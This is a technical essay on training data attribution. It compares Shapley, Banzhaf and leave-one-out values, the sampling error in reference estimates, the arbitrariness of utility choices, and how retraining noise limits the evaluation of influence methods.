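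*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines an average marginal effect that makes the family easier to picture. Each draw picks a probability p, includes each of the other examples with that probability, and measures how much adding zᵢ changes the result. The average marginal effect is the average over many such draws, with a new p each time. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, all subset sizes are equally likely and the average marginal effect is the Shapley value. Fixing p at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, and fixing it at 1 gives leave-one-out. Beta Shapley draws p from a beta distribution, whose two parameters let an analyst favour small or large subsets.

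| Target | Probability of including each other example | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | What would change if only this example were missing? |
| Shapley value | Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | What does this example add on average as the dataset grows from nothing? |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | What does this example add to a random half of the data? |
| Beta Shapley | Drawn from a beta distribution | What does this example add at the stage of growth the analyst cares about? |

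A toy dataset in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026), a paper on pruning training data, shows how the weighting affects redundant examples. Its eight training points form clusters of three, two, two and one. A cluster contributes utility u if at least one of its points is in the training set, and further points from it add nothing.

| Size of the point's cluster | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
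|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | u | u |
| 2 | 0 | u/2 | u/2 |
| 3 | 0 | u/3 | u/4 |

Only the isolated point has a non-zero leave-one-out value. A point in the cluster of three adds u only if neither of its neighbours is present. In a random order, it comes before both neighbours a third of the time, so its average contribution is u/3. In a random subset, each neighbour is absent half the time, so both are absent a quarter of the time and the average contribution is u/4.

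The Shapley value can also fail to distinguish an irreplaceable example from replaceable ones. Suppose the test set contains the clusters in the same proportions as the training set, so that the cluster of three is worth three times as much as the isolated point. Every training point then has the same Shapley value, as Brajovic and colleagues point out.

Splitting credit among copies also rewards copying. In world two, source 1 gets 1/3. If its owner registers the same data again as a separate source, three copies share the 2/3, and the owner collects two of the three shares, or 4/9. Under the Banzhaf value, each copy would get 1/6, and the owner would be no better off than before. The symmetry axiom is fair between sources but not necessarily between owners, and a data market would have to decide whether sources or owners count as the players.

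### Whether the credit must add up

If efficiency singles out the Shapley value, much of the case for using it depends on whether attribution needs efficiency. In a working paper on semivalues, Neyman, Dubey and Weber called efficiency a natural requirement when the aim is fair division. The hospital's data market has that aim, since the payments have to add up to what the analysts paid.

Explaining a single prediction is a different task, because causes do not generally come in shares of a fixed total. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and a model with no training data gives it 0.1. The Shapley values of all the training examples then add up to 0.8, which is an appealingly complete account of the difference. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a game in which the players together earn 1 if all of them take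 part and nothing otherwise. Each player's leave-one-out value is 1, so the total is too small to give every player their marginal contribution.

A data version would be two files, one with images and the other with their labels, that are useless apart. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, which is a sensible payment. Leave-one-out gives at least as good an explanation, which is that removing either file would have left the model unable to learn anything. The requirement that values sum to the total comes from having a budget to divide, which a prediction doesn't have.

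Kwon and Zou call the axiom "not essential" in machine learning for another reason. Multiplying all the Shapley values by a constant breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking of examples unchanged, and many applications use only the ranking. But dropping the axiom also admits the other semivalues, which can rank examples differently. Suppose that in the toy dataset the cluster of three is worth 1 and a cluster of two is worth 0.6. A point in the larger cluster has a Shapley value of 0.33 and a point in the smaller one 0.30. Their Banzhaf values are 0.25 and 0.30, which reverses the order.

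So someone who gives up efficiency has to choose a weighting on other grounds. Lin and colleagues did this when they used the average marginal effect to explain single predictions. Their values do not add up to the total, and they chose the range of p so that subsets of many sizes were well represented.

Linearity is also a substantive assumption, because it depends on the scale of the utility. Mean squared error and its square root always rank regression models identically, but *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows that the Shapley values computed from them can rank the training examples differently. The same problem arises when choosing between probability and log-probability as the utility for a single prediction. A leave-one-out ranking does not change under any such rescaling, since it depends only on how the models with one example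 missing rank against one another.

### Whether tiny training sets should count

The Shapley value averages an example's effect on utility over all subsets of each size, then weights every size equally, so training sets of five examples count as much as training sets of five million. In practice the small sets often contribute more, because most models improve quickly at first and slowly later. When examples arrive in a random order, the average credit for the k-th to arrive is the rise in average utility from k − 1 examples to k. If a model makes 80% of its total gain on the first tenth of the data, then 80% of all the Shapley credit comes from comparing models trained on a tenth of the data or less.

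Nobody would deploy such models, and some of them are not well defined. Diehl and Wilson give the example of an ordinary linear regression with 1,000 records and 100 input variables. With fewer than 100 records the regression has no unique solution, so v(T) is undefined for those subsets, which carry a tenth of the Shapley weight. An analyst could use a regularised regression for them, reasoning that anyone with 80 records would have done so, or could give them the same value as having no data. Both choices are defensible, and neither changes the model trained on the full data.

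The size below which a subset counts as worthless can greatly affect Shapley values. Diehl and Wilson varied this threshold from zero to 10% of the dataset and normalised the values to average 1. On a credit dataset, the median example's highest value across thresholds was about 5 above its lowest, and for some examples the difference reached 15. Software can set the threshold without the analyst noticing, as the OpenDataVal package does by ignoring subsets of fewer than five examples. Rankings by the Banzhaf value were much more stable, because it gives small subsets so little weight. The threshold doesn't affect leave-one-out, which uses only the full dataset and the subsets with one example missing.

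A good argument on the other side is that single examples make a visible difference mainly in small subsets. Lin and colleagues planted poisoned images in CIFAR-10 training data and measured how strongly models gave a test image the wrong label the poison was meant to produce. Removing up to half of the training data at random had no effect, so near the full dataset the influence of any one example was close to zero. The poison's effect appeared only as the subsets grew from 10% to 50% of the data. Kwon and Zou used 200 examples, 10% of them mislabeled, and found that the marginal contributions of good and bad examples differed clearly on small subsets. On subsets of more than 150 examples, the contributions were statistically indistinguishable in all four datasets. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) defines a semivalue that uses only small subsets and in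 practice does as well as the Shapley value.

These results are a good reason to use small subsets to find bad data, since a wrong label is wrong whatever else is in the training set. They are a weaker reason to include small subsets in the definition of what caused a prediction. A model trained on 200 examples may learn something from one of them that it would have learned anyway from the full dataset. An example may also matter only once the model has learned enough from other data to use it, as a passage on tax law is of little use to a model that cannot yet read English. Diehl and Wilson note that a language model may need thousands of examples before it produces anything meaningful, and below that size marginal contributions are almost useless for explaining the model people use.

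## How far Shapley values can serve as a yardstick

Computing exact Shapley values for n training examples requires the utility of all 2ⁿ subsets, and measuring each utility normally takes a training run. Ten examples need 1,024 runs, and fifty need about 10¹⁵, which is infeasible even for a small model. Most reference Shapley values for real models are therefore estimates with their own error.

### Sampling random orders

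The standard method, permutation sampling, uses the fact that a Shapley value is an average over random orders:

1. Put the n examples in a random order.
2. Train on the first example, then on the first two, and so on up to all n, and record the utility each time.
3. Credit each example with the change in utility when it joined.
4. Repeat for T random orders and average each example's credits.

This takes T × n training runs instead of 2ⁿ. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The credits within each order always add up to the total gain in utility, so the estimated values satisfy the efficiency axiom after a single order. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

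The sampling error can be large for a single example. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 500 random orders on datasets of 200 training examples. If one of those examples turns a wrong answer to some query into a right one in 1 order out of 200, and otherwise makes no difference, its Shapley value for that query is 0.005. An estimate from 500 orders has a standard error of about 0.003, more than half the value itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the value would take about 20,000 orders, or 4 million training runs. Averaging over many queries, as validation accuracy does, reduces the error, but attribution is often about one query.

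Ghorbani and Zou reduced the number of training runs by stopping partway through each ordering of the examples. Once further examples seem to make little difference, all the remaining ones get zero credit for that ordering. This biases the estimate by an amount that depends on the cut-off. The bias affects contributions to large subsets, which are the closest to leave-one-out.

### Exact values in special cases

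A few kinds of model have exact Shapley values that need no sampling. The best-known is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a query by a vote among the K training examples closest to it. Its utility for a query is the share of those K neighbours with the right label. Number the training examples from nearest to farthest, and let cₖ be 1 if the k-th has the right label and 0 if not. Jia and colleagues found in 2019 that the values then follow one by one, starting from the farthest example:

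φₙ = cₙ / n

φₖ = φₖ₊₁ + [(cₖ − cₖ₊₁) / K] · [min(K, k) / k]

In a case with K = 1 and three training examples, the nearest and farthest have the right label and the middle one has the wrong label. The farthest gets a Shapley value of 1/3, the middle one 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1 because the full dataset gives the right prediction for the query.

These values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Using them as a reference for a neural network assumes that both models benefit from the same examples. Tian and colleagues made a similar substitution when they valued fine-tuning data for language models with FreeShap, which avoids retraining by replacing fine-tuning with a regression based on the model's gradients.

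Researchers can also invent utility functions with known Shapley values. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds such functions by adding up the simple all-or-nothing functions from the uniqueness proof, whose Shapley values are known. This is a good test of whether an estimator works, although real training may produce utilities of a quite different shape.

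### Fifty states and 200,000 training runs

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark from real data, with the 50 US states as players. The task is to predict from census survey records whether a resident of Pennsylvania earns more than $50,000. Each state supplies 500 training records, and the utility of a group of states depends on the model's loss on 1,000 held-out records from Pennsylvania. The researchers computed the reference values with 4,000 evaluations per state, or 200,000 trained models. The estimators under test were limited to 200 evaluations per state, or 10,000 models.

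The reference came from an estimator called OFA, which samples subsets instead of orders. For each state, it averages the sampled utilities separately by subset size and by whether the subset includes that state, then combines these averages into the state's value. Every trained model therefore contributes to all 50 values.

If the reference and a method err independently, and neither is biased, the method's measured squared error is on average the sum of its own and the reference's. Even a perfect method would then appear to have an error as large as the reference's. Expected squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so with 20 times the budget, the reference should have about a twentieth of the squared error that OFA has at 10,000 evaluations. That is accurate enough to compare OFA with methods a few times better, but a method with a twentieth of OFA's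 squared error would appear to have twice its actual squared error.

A reader therefore needs the standard error of each player's reference value, to compare with the differences between players. The simplest way to estimate it is to compute the reference several times from separate samples and see how closely the values and rankings agree. The number of evaluations alone doesn't show whether the reference is precise enough, since 4,000 per state may be ample when the states differ a lot but too few when they are nearly alike.

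Better estimators can reduce the error without more training. Liu and colleagues propose EASE, which fits a simple formula to the sampled utilities, computes the formula's Shapley values exactly, and uses sampling only to correct for the difference between the formula and the real utility. A pilot stage uses 20% of the runs to find the subset sizes where this difference matters most, and later sampling concentrates on those sizes. On the states benchmark, EASE had the lowest error of the methods tested over most of the budget range.

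### Choosing the utility function

More sampling does not settle which utility function to use. Diehl and Wilson measured how much this choice matters on three classification and two regression datasets, varying one decision at a time. These decisions included the small-subset threshold and, for regression, whether to use mean squared error or its square root.

The third, for classification, was the penalty for a false positive. They defined the utility as the true positive rate minus p/(1 − p) times the false positive rate, and varied p from 0.5 to 0.6 in 100 steps, which raises the penalty from 1 to 1.5. An analyst deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong diagnosis could easily be unsure by that much.

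The instability of a training example is the gap between its best and worst rank, as a fraction of the dataset. An example whose rank ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile has a gap of 0.5. Every dataset had some examples whose rank barely moved, but the median example's rank could shift significantly. Shapley rankings moved most when the small-subset threshold changed. Banzhaf rankings, which hardly depend on that threshold, were about as unstable as Shapley rankings under the other two choices.

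Such shifts can change which examples an analyst drops. If the analyst drops the lowest-valued 10% of the data, between 2% and 5% of all examples would be dropped under one version of the utility but kept under another. In a dataset of 1,000, where the rule drops 100 examples, that is 20 to 50 examples. The number could be larger if the analyst is unsure about several choices at once.

Diehl and Wilson also show that someone who wants to favour a particular group of examples can search for a suitable utility with little extra computation. For instance, they can compute the average utilities at each subset size once and reuse them for every possible small-subset threshold. The same freedom is a problem for benchmarks, because a developer could settle, even in good faith, on the utility under which a new method agrees best with the reference. Fixing the utility before computing any scores would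 prevent this, and repeating the comparison under other defensible utilities would show how much the result depends on the choice. Diehl and Wilson point to a 2021 study of chest X-rays by Tang and colleagues as a good example, because it repeated the valuation with other model architectures and test sets.

### Many utility functions, one list of values

Even exact Shapley values for an agreed utility function omit most of the information in that function. Suppose someone has only the list of Shapley values and wants to know which of two subsets of the training data, S₁ or S₂, would give the better model, without training on either. A test is any rule that turns this list into a probability h of answering "S₂ is better".

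Wang and colleagues score a test by adding two probabilities, its lowest probability of a correct answer over all utility functions for which S₂ is better and its lowest over all those for which it is not. Flipping a coin scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. They prove that, with no restriction on the utility function, no test based only on Shapley values can score more than 1.

Many different utility functions have the same Shapley values. If the empty set has utility zero, a utility function on n examples consists of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each nonempty subset, and the Shapley formula reduces them to n. With 20 examples, about a million numbers become 20.

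Shapley values lose some of the information in a utility function, so different utilities can have the same Shapley values. Pick a group G of at least two examples, and let the utility of a subset be 1 if it contains exactly one member of G and 0 otherwise. In a random order, the first member of G to arrive adds 1, the second subtracts 1, and no other example changes the utility. Each member is as likely to come first as second, so every Shapley value is zero. Adding any multiple of this function to a utility therefore leaves the Shapley values unchanged. For example, adding one third of the function for sources 1 and 2 turns world one of the earlier three-source example into world two.

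If there are at least three training examples and neither subset is empty or the full dataset, we can always choose G so that one subset contains exactly one member of G and the other does not. Adding a large enough multiple of the function makes the subset with exactly one member of G better, and subtracting a large enough multiple makes the other subset better. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the test outputs "S₂ is better" with the same probability h. It is therefore right with probability h in one case and 1 − h in the other, and these add up to 1.

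Wang and colleagues extend the result to a family of semivalues that includes leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value. It holds for leave-one-out because subsets that lack two or more examples don't affect leave-one-out influences. The exception is when S₁ and S₂ each lack just one example. The leave-one-out influences of the two missing examples then determine which subset is better, because they measure the effect of removing each one, whereas Shapley values don't determine this even in that case.

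Tian and colleagues object that the utility obtained by training a model on data is never arbitrary, so a negative result about arbitrary functions need not apply to it. This is a fair objection to the proof, which may need utilities that no learning algorithm would produce. But the three-source example requires only that two owners have the same data, and large training sets contain many near-copies.

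### When the highest values make the best subset

Wang and colleagues describe two situations in which picking the examples with the highest Shapley values works. In the first, the data are a mixture of clean and bad examples, and swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers the utility, whatever else is in the subset. Every clean example then has at least as high a Shapley value as every bad one. If there are k clean examples, they are the best subset of size k, because such swaps can turn any other subset of that size into this one. The guarantee holds only for size k and doesn't help choose among the clean examples.

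The second situation covers every subset size, but it requires each example to have a fixed weight and the utility to be an increasing function of the subset's total weight. Wang and colleagues call such utilities monotonically transformed modular functions. A heavier example then adds at least as much as a lighter one to any subset that has neither, so the Shapley values rank the examples by weight, and the k heaviest form the best subset of size k. One case is a kernel classifier, in which each training example's vote on a query is weighted by their similarity. The classifier gets the query right when the correct label has the most weighted votes.

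Their experiments fit this picture. They estimated Shapley values from 40,000 utility evaluations, trained logistic regression models on the highest-valued examples, and compared these models with ones trained on 50,000 random subsets of each size. With the original labels, the highest-valued subsets were slightly better or even worse than the average random subset, and fell well short of the best one. When they flipped a large share of the labels, the highest-valued subsets matched or beat the best random one. These results suggest that finding wrong labels, a popular demonstration of Shapley values, is weak evidence that the values rank good examples correctly.

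Wang and colleagues also give a rough way to predict whether selection will work. For 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half of the labels flipped, they fitted a monotonically transformed modular function to the sampled utilities and measured how much variation it left unexplained. Selection worked better where the fit was closer. Where the fit was poor, results varied widely, so the fit was less useful for prediction.

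Redundancy also limits how far high values can be trusted to identify the best subset of the data. Tian and colleagues summarise a 2025 result by Chi and colleagues that bounds the utility of the highest-valued examples. It applies when adding data never lowers utility and each example adds less as the dataset grows. Let r be the smallest ratio, over all examples, of an example's contribution when added last to its contribution on its own. The m highest-valued examples then have at least r² times the utility of the best subset of size m, or 81% if r is 0.9. If the dataset contains an exact duplicate, r is zero because the duplicate's leave-one-out influence is zero, so the result guarantees nothing.

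### A separate value for each validation item

Tian and colleagues argue that Shapley selection fails mainly because validation accuracy averages over many items, and different training examples help with different items. They describe two training examples that both had a Shapley value of 0.0036 for validation accuracy. The two examples' values for individual validation items had a correlation of only 0.176, so they helped with largely different items.

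Their method, NASH, keeps a Shapley value for every pair of training example and validation item. This takes no extra training runs, since computing accuracy already involves checking each answer. For each item v, NASH adds up the values of the selected examples to get a sum û(v). It then adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases

−Σ exp(−λ û(v)),

where the sum runs over all validation items and λ is a positive constant. Extra credit counts for little on an item that the selected examples already support strongly, and for more on a neglected one. Simply adding up the û(v) would bring back ordinary Shapley selection, because of the linearity axiom.

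In world two of the three-source example, sources 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for items of kind A, 1/2 for kind B and 0 for kind C. Source 3 has values of 0, 0 and 1. All three sources have the same ordinary Shapley value, but for any λ NASH picks the best pair, choosing one of the first two sources and then source 3. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem covers only tests that use a single list of Shapley values, and NASH uses a separate list for each validation item.

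The theory behind NASH assumes that a training example's effect on a given item is consistent: it may turn wrong answers right or right answers wrong, but not both. On one dataset, the median training example violated this assumption in 0.025% of sampled contributions. Most contributions are zero, so violations make up a larger share of the contributions that change the answer. If an example changes the answer in 1 case out of 200, a rate of 0.025% means that one in twenty of those changes goes against the example's usual direction.

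Tian and colleagues tested NASH on logistic regression and on fine-tuning two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. In the main experiments, NASH gave higher validation accuracy than random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every subset size. On the language models, it also beat influence functions and TracIn. Without added noise, ordinary Shapley selection was sometimes no better than random. It improved when the researchers added wrong labels, but NASH still did better. NASH also helped with other semivalues, although leave-one-out still did worse than the Shapley value.

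The results are good evidence that a single Shapley value per example discards information that matters for selection, but weaker evidence of how large the gain would be in practice. The values for the language models came from FreeShap's substitute for fine-tuning. The researchers also judged the subsets by validation accuracy, which is what NASH tries to maximise, so some of the gain may not carry over to new data.

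### Matching the values and predicting a change

A method that correlates highly with a Shapley reference estimates the examples' average contributions well, under one utility function and within the reference's sampling error. This is the right test if the goal is to divide a payment by Shapley's rule, but not if it is to predict the effect of removing certain examples or to choose which of two datasets to train on, because even exact Shapley values can fail at either task.

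A method can also predict changes well but match the reference poorly. NASH improves selection by departing from the ranking that Shapley values for accuracy would give. An evaluator who scored its choices by their agreement with that ranking would penalize the departures that improve selection.

Testing a predicted change directly also takes much less computation. Comparing two subsets takes two training runs, or a few more to average out the randomness of training. Computing the reference values for the 50 states took 200,000 training runs, and those 50 values alone are not enough to tell which of two groups of states makes the better training set.

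## Retraining noise in the reference values

A few training runs are enough to compare two training sets when they produce very different models. A single example usually makes very little difference, and two neural networks trained on identical data can differ by more than that because their initial parameters and the order of the examples are random.

The variation can be large even in current models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter language model that differed only in their seed. Two runs had mean benchmark scores near 76, and the third had 68.7. The best and worst runs were 7.7 points apart, while the largest effect of any change to the data or the recipe was 6.3 points, even though those changes affected far more than one training example.

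Retraining once without an example measures the example's influence plus the difference caused by randomness in the two training runs. If that random difference is larger than the influence, the reference value contains little information about the example.

### Averaging over training runs

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how consistent leave-one-out influences are between training runs. They trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, and on about 800 images of the handwritten letters A and B. They retrained without each image in turn, starting from the full model's initial parameters, then repeated the whole procedure from different initial parameters.

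For a given test image, the two lists of influences had an average Pearson correlation of 0.043 on the digits and 0.008 on the letters. The top tenths of the two lists shared 18.8% of their images on the digits and 11.6% on the letters, compared with the 10% expected from two random lists.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard concluded that a leave-one-out influence from one run is a poor gold standard, and proposed averaging influence over many runs. Writing ξ for everything random in training, the expected leave-one-out influence is

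expected influence of zᵢ = E[f(θ(S, ξ))] − E[f(θ(S∖{zᵢ}, ξ))],

where E is the average over ξ. Wang and colleagues, in their work on inverse Hessian-vector products, define an evaluation score on this basis and call it expected leave-one-out, or ELOO.

The definition removes the noise from the target, but an evaluator can only estimate the two averages. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged over two separate sets of 20 models, the two sets of results had a Pearson correlation of 0.595 on the digits but a Spearman correlation of only 0.130. A few images probably had large effects that appeared in both sets, while the order of the rest was still mostly noise. On the letters, both correlations remained close to zero.

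### How many runs one effect takes

Some invented numbers show why 20 models can be too few. Suppose an example raises the probability of the right answer by 0.001 on average, and that this probability has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs on the same data. An evaluator trains R models with the example and R models without it, all with independent seeds. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

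√(2 × 0.02² / R).

Reducing the standard error to 0.0005, half the effect, requires R = 3,200, or 6,400 training runs to measure one influence. The full-data models can be reused for other examples, but each further example needs another 3,200 runs. This standard is still lenient, because a significance test at the usual 5% level would detect the effect only about half the time. Measuring an effect half as large with the same relative precision would take four times as many runs.

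Pairing the runs, so that both runs in a pair share a seed, can reduce these numbers. If a lucky seed raises the measurement in both, the luck cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. With a correlation of ρ between paired runs, the standard error becomes

√(2 × 0.02² × (1 − ρ) / R).

At ρ = 0.9, 320 pairs are enough. Pairing doesn't change the target, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages.

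The value of ρ depends on the details of training. If the evaluator deletes an example from a shuffled list, every later example moves up one place and nearly every later batch changes. *LoRIF* avoided this by deleting the sequence from its own batch, leaving that batch with seven sequences instead of eight and all other batches unchanged. Small differences can still grow during training, so an evaluator has to measure ρ rather than assume it is 0.9. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments, the influences varied greatly from seed to seed even though the retrained models shared their initial parameters with the full models.

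Noise in the reference also limits the correlation that any method can reach. Suppose the true expected influences of different examples on a query have a standard deviation of 0.001, with the same run-to-run standard deviation of 0.02. If a method returned every expected influence exactly, its Pearson correlation with the reference would still be only about

1 / √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true influences. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use this relation to correct the LDS for retraining noise.

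Here λ is 0.02²/0.001² = 400. The full-data models add nothing to λ, because they shift every influence for a given query by the same amount, which doesn't affect a correlation. If all the retrained models share their seeds and correlate at 0.9, λ falls to 40.

| Runs per removed example | Highest correlation, independent seeds | Highest correlation, shared seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
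| 10 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

With one run per removal, a perfect method would be hard to tell from a random one.

### Testing whether an influence exceeds the noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, examined how often the noise is larger than the influence. They trained on 150 MNIST images of three digits and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, sets small enough that they could retrain with each image left out in turn. With 900 test images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, this gave 135,000 and 250,000 pairs of a training image and a test image.

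For the full data and for each removal, they trained a two-layer convolutional network from ten seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models. They then tested, for each pair of images, whether the average influence differed from zero. The table gives the mean p-values for leave-one-out:

| What varied between runs | MNIST, 150 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images |
|---|---|---|
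| Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batch order only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

(The paper elsewhere gives 0.623 instead of 0.487.) Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise often hides the influence of a single image, and that initialisation adds more noise than batch order does. In other experiments, a vision transformer had a mean p-value of 0.786 on the same 150 digits when only batch order varied. The two-layer network had a mean of 0.761 when they trained it on all 60,000 MNIST images from varying initial parameters.

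These p-values are unreliable because the test uses the wrong standard error. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted each of the 50 full-data models from each of the 50 retrained ones, then divided the variance of the 2,500 differences by 2,500. But the differences are not independent, because each model appears in 50 of them. With 50 independent models on each side, the divisor should be 50, so the test understates the standard error by a factor of √50, or about 7. The understatement is even larger because five checkpoints from one run are more alike than models from five separate runs.

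On its own, this error would make the p-values too small, and the true noise would be even more dominant than the table suggests. But a second error raises them. Both sides used the same initial parameters, so the noise they share cancels in the subtraction, but the test still counts it. If no image had any influence, a sound test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, and real influences would lower the mean. A mean of 0.692 therefore suggests that the test overstated the noise on CIFAR-10 despite the wrong divisor.

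The second error would outweigh the first only if the paired models correlated at more than 0.98, which is possible for small networks whose training sets differ by one image. Chance may also have contributed, since all 250,000 pairs depend on the same ten seeds. A sounder test would average the five checkpoints of each run, take the difference between the two runs that share a seed, and use the ten resulting differences.

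Nguyen and colleagues also compared leave-one-out with four measures of influence that need less computation, including influence functions and gradient products. On the small MNIST set, none of the four measures' average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out influences. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because ten seeds may be too few for even perfect scores to correlate well.

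They recommend evaluating methods on pairs of images where the influence clearly exceeds the noise, and they found such pairs in all their experiments with convolutional networks. On pairs with p-values below 0.05, the methods agreed somewhat better with leave-one-out, though still weakly. The advice is sensible, but among 250,000 pairs with no influence at all, a sound test would still pass about 12,500 at the 5% level. The test also tends to select pairs whose measured influence was exaggerated by chance, so an evaluator should measure the selected pairs again with new seeds before using them as a reference.

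### Non-significant and zero are different results

A high p-value does not show that a training example had no influence. In the invented example, 50 independent runs on each side would give a standard error of 0.004, so the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.008 either side of the estimate. That interval would usually include zero, the true influence of 0.001 and influences several times larger. The result would be non-significant because the experiment was too small to distinguish between these values.

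*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes how to show that a difference is negligible. The experimenter sets a margin in advance, below which the difference wouldn't matter, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there is no effect.

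Knopov and Shvai's earlier work shows how demanding the standard is. They compared two training methods, with two runs of each, on a 0-to-1 measure of classification quality. The methods differed by less than 0.006, within the chosen margin of 0.01, but the test could not confirm that they were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of confirming equivalence. An 80% chance would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

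Single examples need much smaller margins. Suppose an example has no influence and the standard deviation is still 0.02. An evaluator then needs about 6,900 independent runs on each side for an 80% chance of showing that the example's influence is within 0.001 of zero.

Many small influences can add up, so an investigator who dismissed every example with a non-significant influence could dismiss a thousand examples that together determined the model's answer.

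### Influence as a change in the distribution of outcomes

An average over seeds also hides how an example's effect varies between runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. Their expected influences are equal, but a developer who will retrain once should probably remove the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

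Panda and colleagues instead define influence by how easily models trained with the example can be distinguished from models trained without it. If both sets of measurements follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, influence depends only on the difference in means divided by that standard deviation. In the invented example this is 0.001/0.02 = 0.05. Someone guessing from one model's measurement whether the example was in its training set would be right about 51% of the time.

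Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose a more general definition. They treat the measurement as a random quantity with one distribution when the example is in the training set and another when it isn't, and define influence as a difference between the two distributions. They consider three ways to measure it:

- Mean influence is the difference between the averages, which is the expected leave-one-out influence.
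- Variance influence is the increase in variance when the example is removed.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance between the two distributions as a whole. For equal numbers of runs, one can compute it by sorting both sets of outcomes, matching lowest with lowest and so on up, and taking the root mean square of the gaps.

Suppose three runs with an example give the right answer probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three runs without it give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, so the mean influence is zero, even though the example made training more predictable. Removing the example raises the variance from about 0.007 to 0.06, and the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.16.

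Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a simple regression problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, but removing its neighbour changed the distribution of predictions most, because they then varied much more between runs. They also ranked random subsets of two real datasets by mean, variance and Wasserstein influence. The top tenths by mean and variance influence shared only 8% of their members on one dataset and 11% on the other, about what would be expected by chance. The top tenths by mean and Wasserstein influence overlapped much more, at 47% and 54%.

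Neither alternative reduces the number of runs needed. Variances are hard to estimate from a few runs, especially when an occasional run collapses, as one of the three 35-billion-parameter runs did. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of runs on exactly the same data is almost always above zero, so noise inflates every example's influence instead of averaging out. An evaluator would need to compare each distance with the distance between two sets of full-data runs.

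### Agreement that rises with the number of seeds

The same paper contains the best evidence that noise can account for poor agreement with leave-one-out. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers to predict concrete strength from eight inputs. They used unrolled differentiation to predict how removing a single example would change the network's output for one query. They then retrained without each example, using many seeds.

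Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". In individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. The correlation between the average predicted and average actual outputs approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds, even though the average outputs for different removals differed only slightly.

The seeds for the full-data and retrained models were chosen independently, so a good reference doesn't require pairing them, although pairing may greatly reduce the compute needed. The predictions were also averaged over seeds, so the extra seeds improved both the predictions and the reference values. Some of the rise in correlation may therefore come from steadier predictions rather than a better reference.

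The experiment shows that a method can be accurate on average and still look useless when compared with a noisy reference. We can't conclude that reference noise explains every poor result, because the network was tiny, the result is for one query, and unrolled differentiation follows the training run more closely than the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

### Fifty paired seeds on a language model

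The 2,550-run leave-one-out test in *LoRIF*, described earlier, uses this kind of averaging on GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model. Each reference value is the mean of 50 paired differences, one per seed. The researchers switched off dropout and made the computations deterministic, so the two runs in a pair differed only by the removal. They also averaged each method's scores over the 50 full-data models.

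| Method | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA, the method it builds on | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

Both methods clearly track the leave-one-out influences to some extent, which is notable for randomly drawn sequences. It is less certain that LoRIF is the better method. The researchers obtained the intervals by resampling the 487 queries, but every query depends on the same 50 removed sequences and the same 2,550 models, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of sequences and seeds. A different 50 sequences might change both correlations, and perhaps the 0.032 gap between them.

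It is also unclear how much of the gap between 0.397 and 1 is due to the method. To help answer this with the existing runs, one could split the 50 seeds into two sets of 25, compute the reference values from each set, and correlate them. If that correlation were 0.3, for instance, even perfect scores would reach only about 0.68 against the full reference, and 0.397 would look much better.

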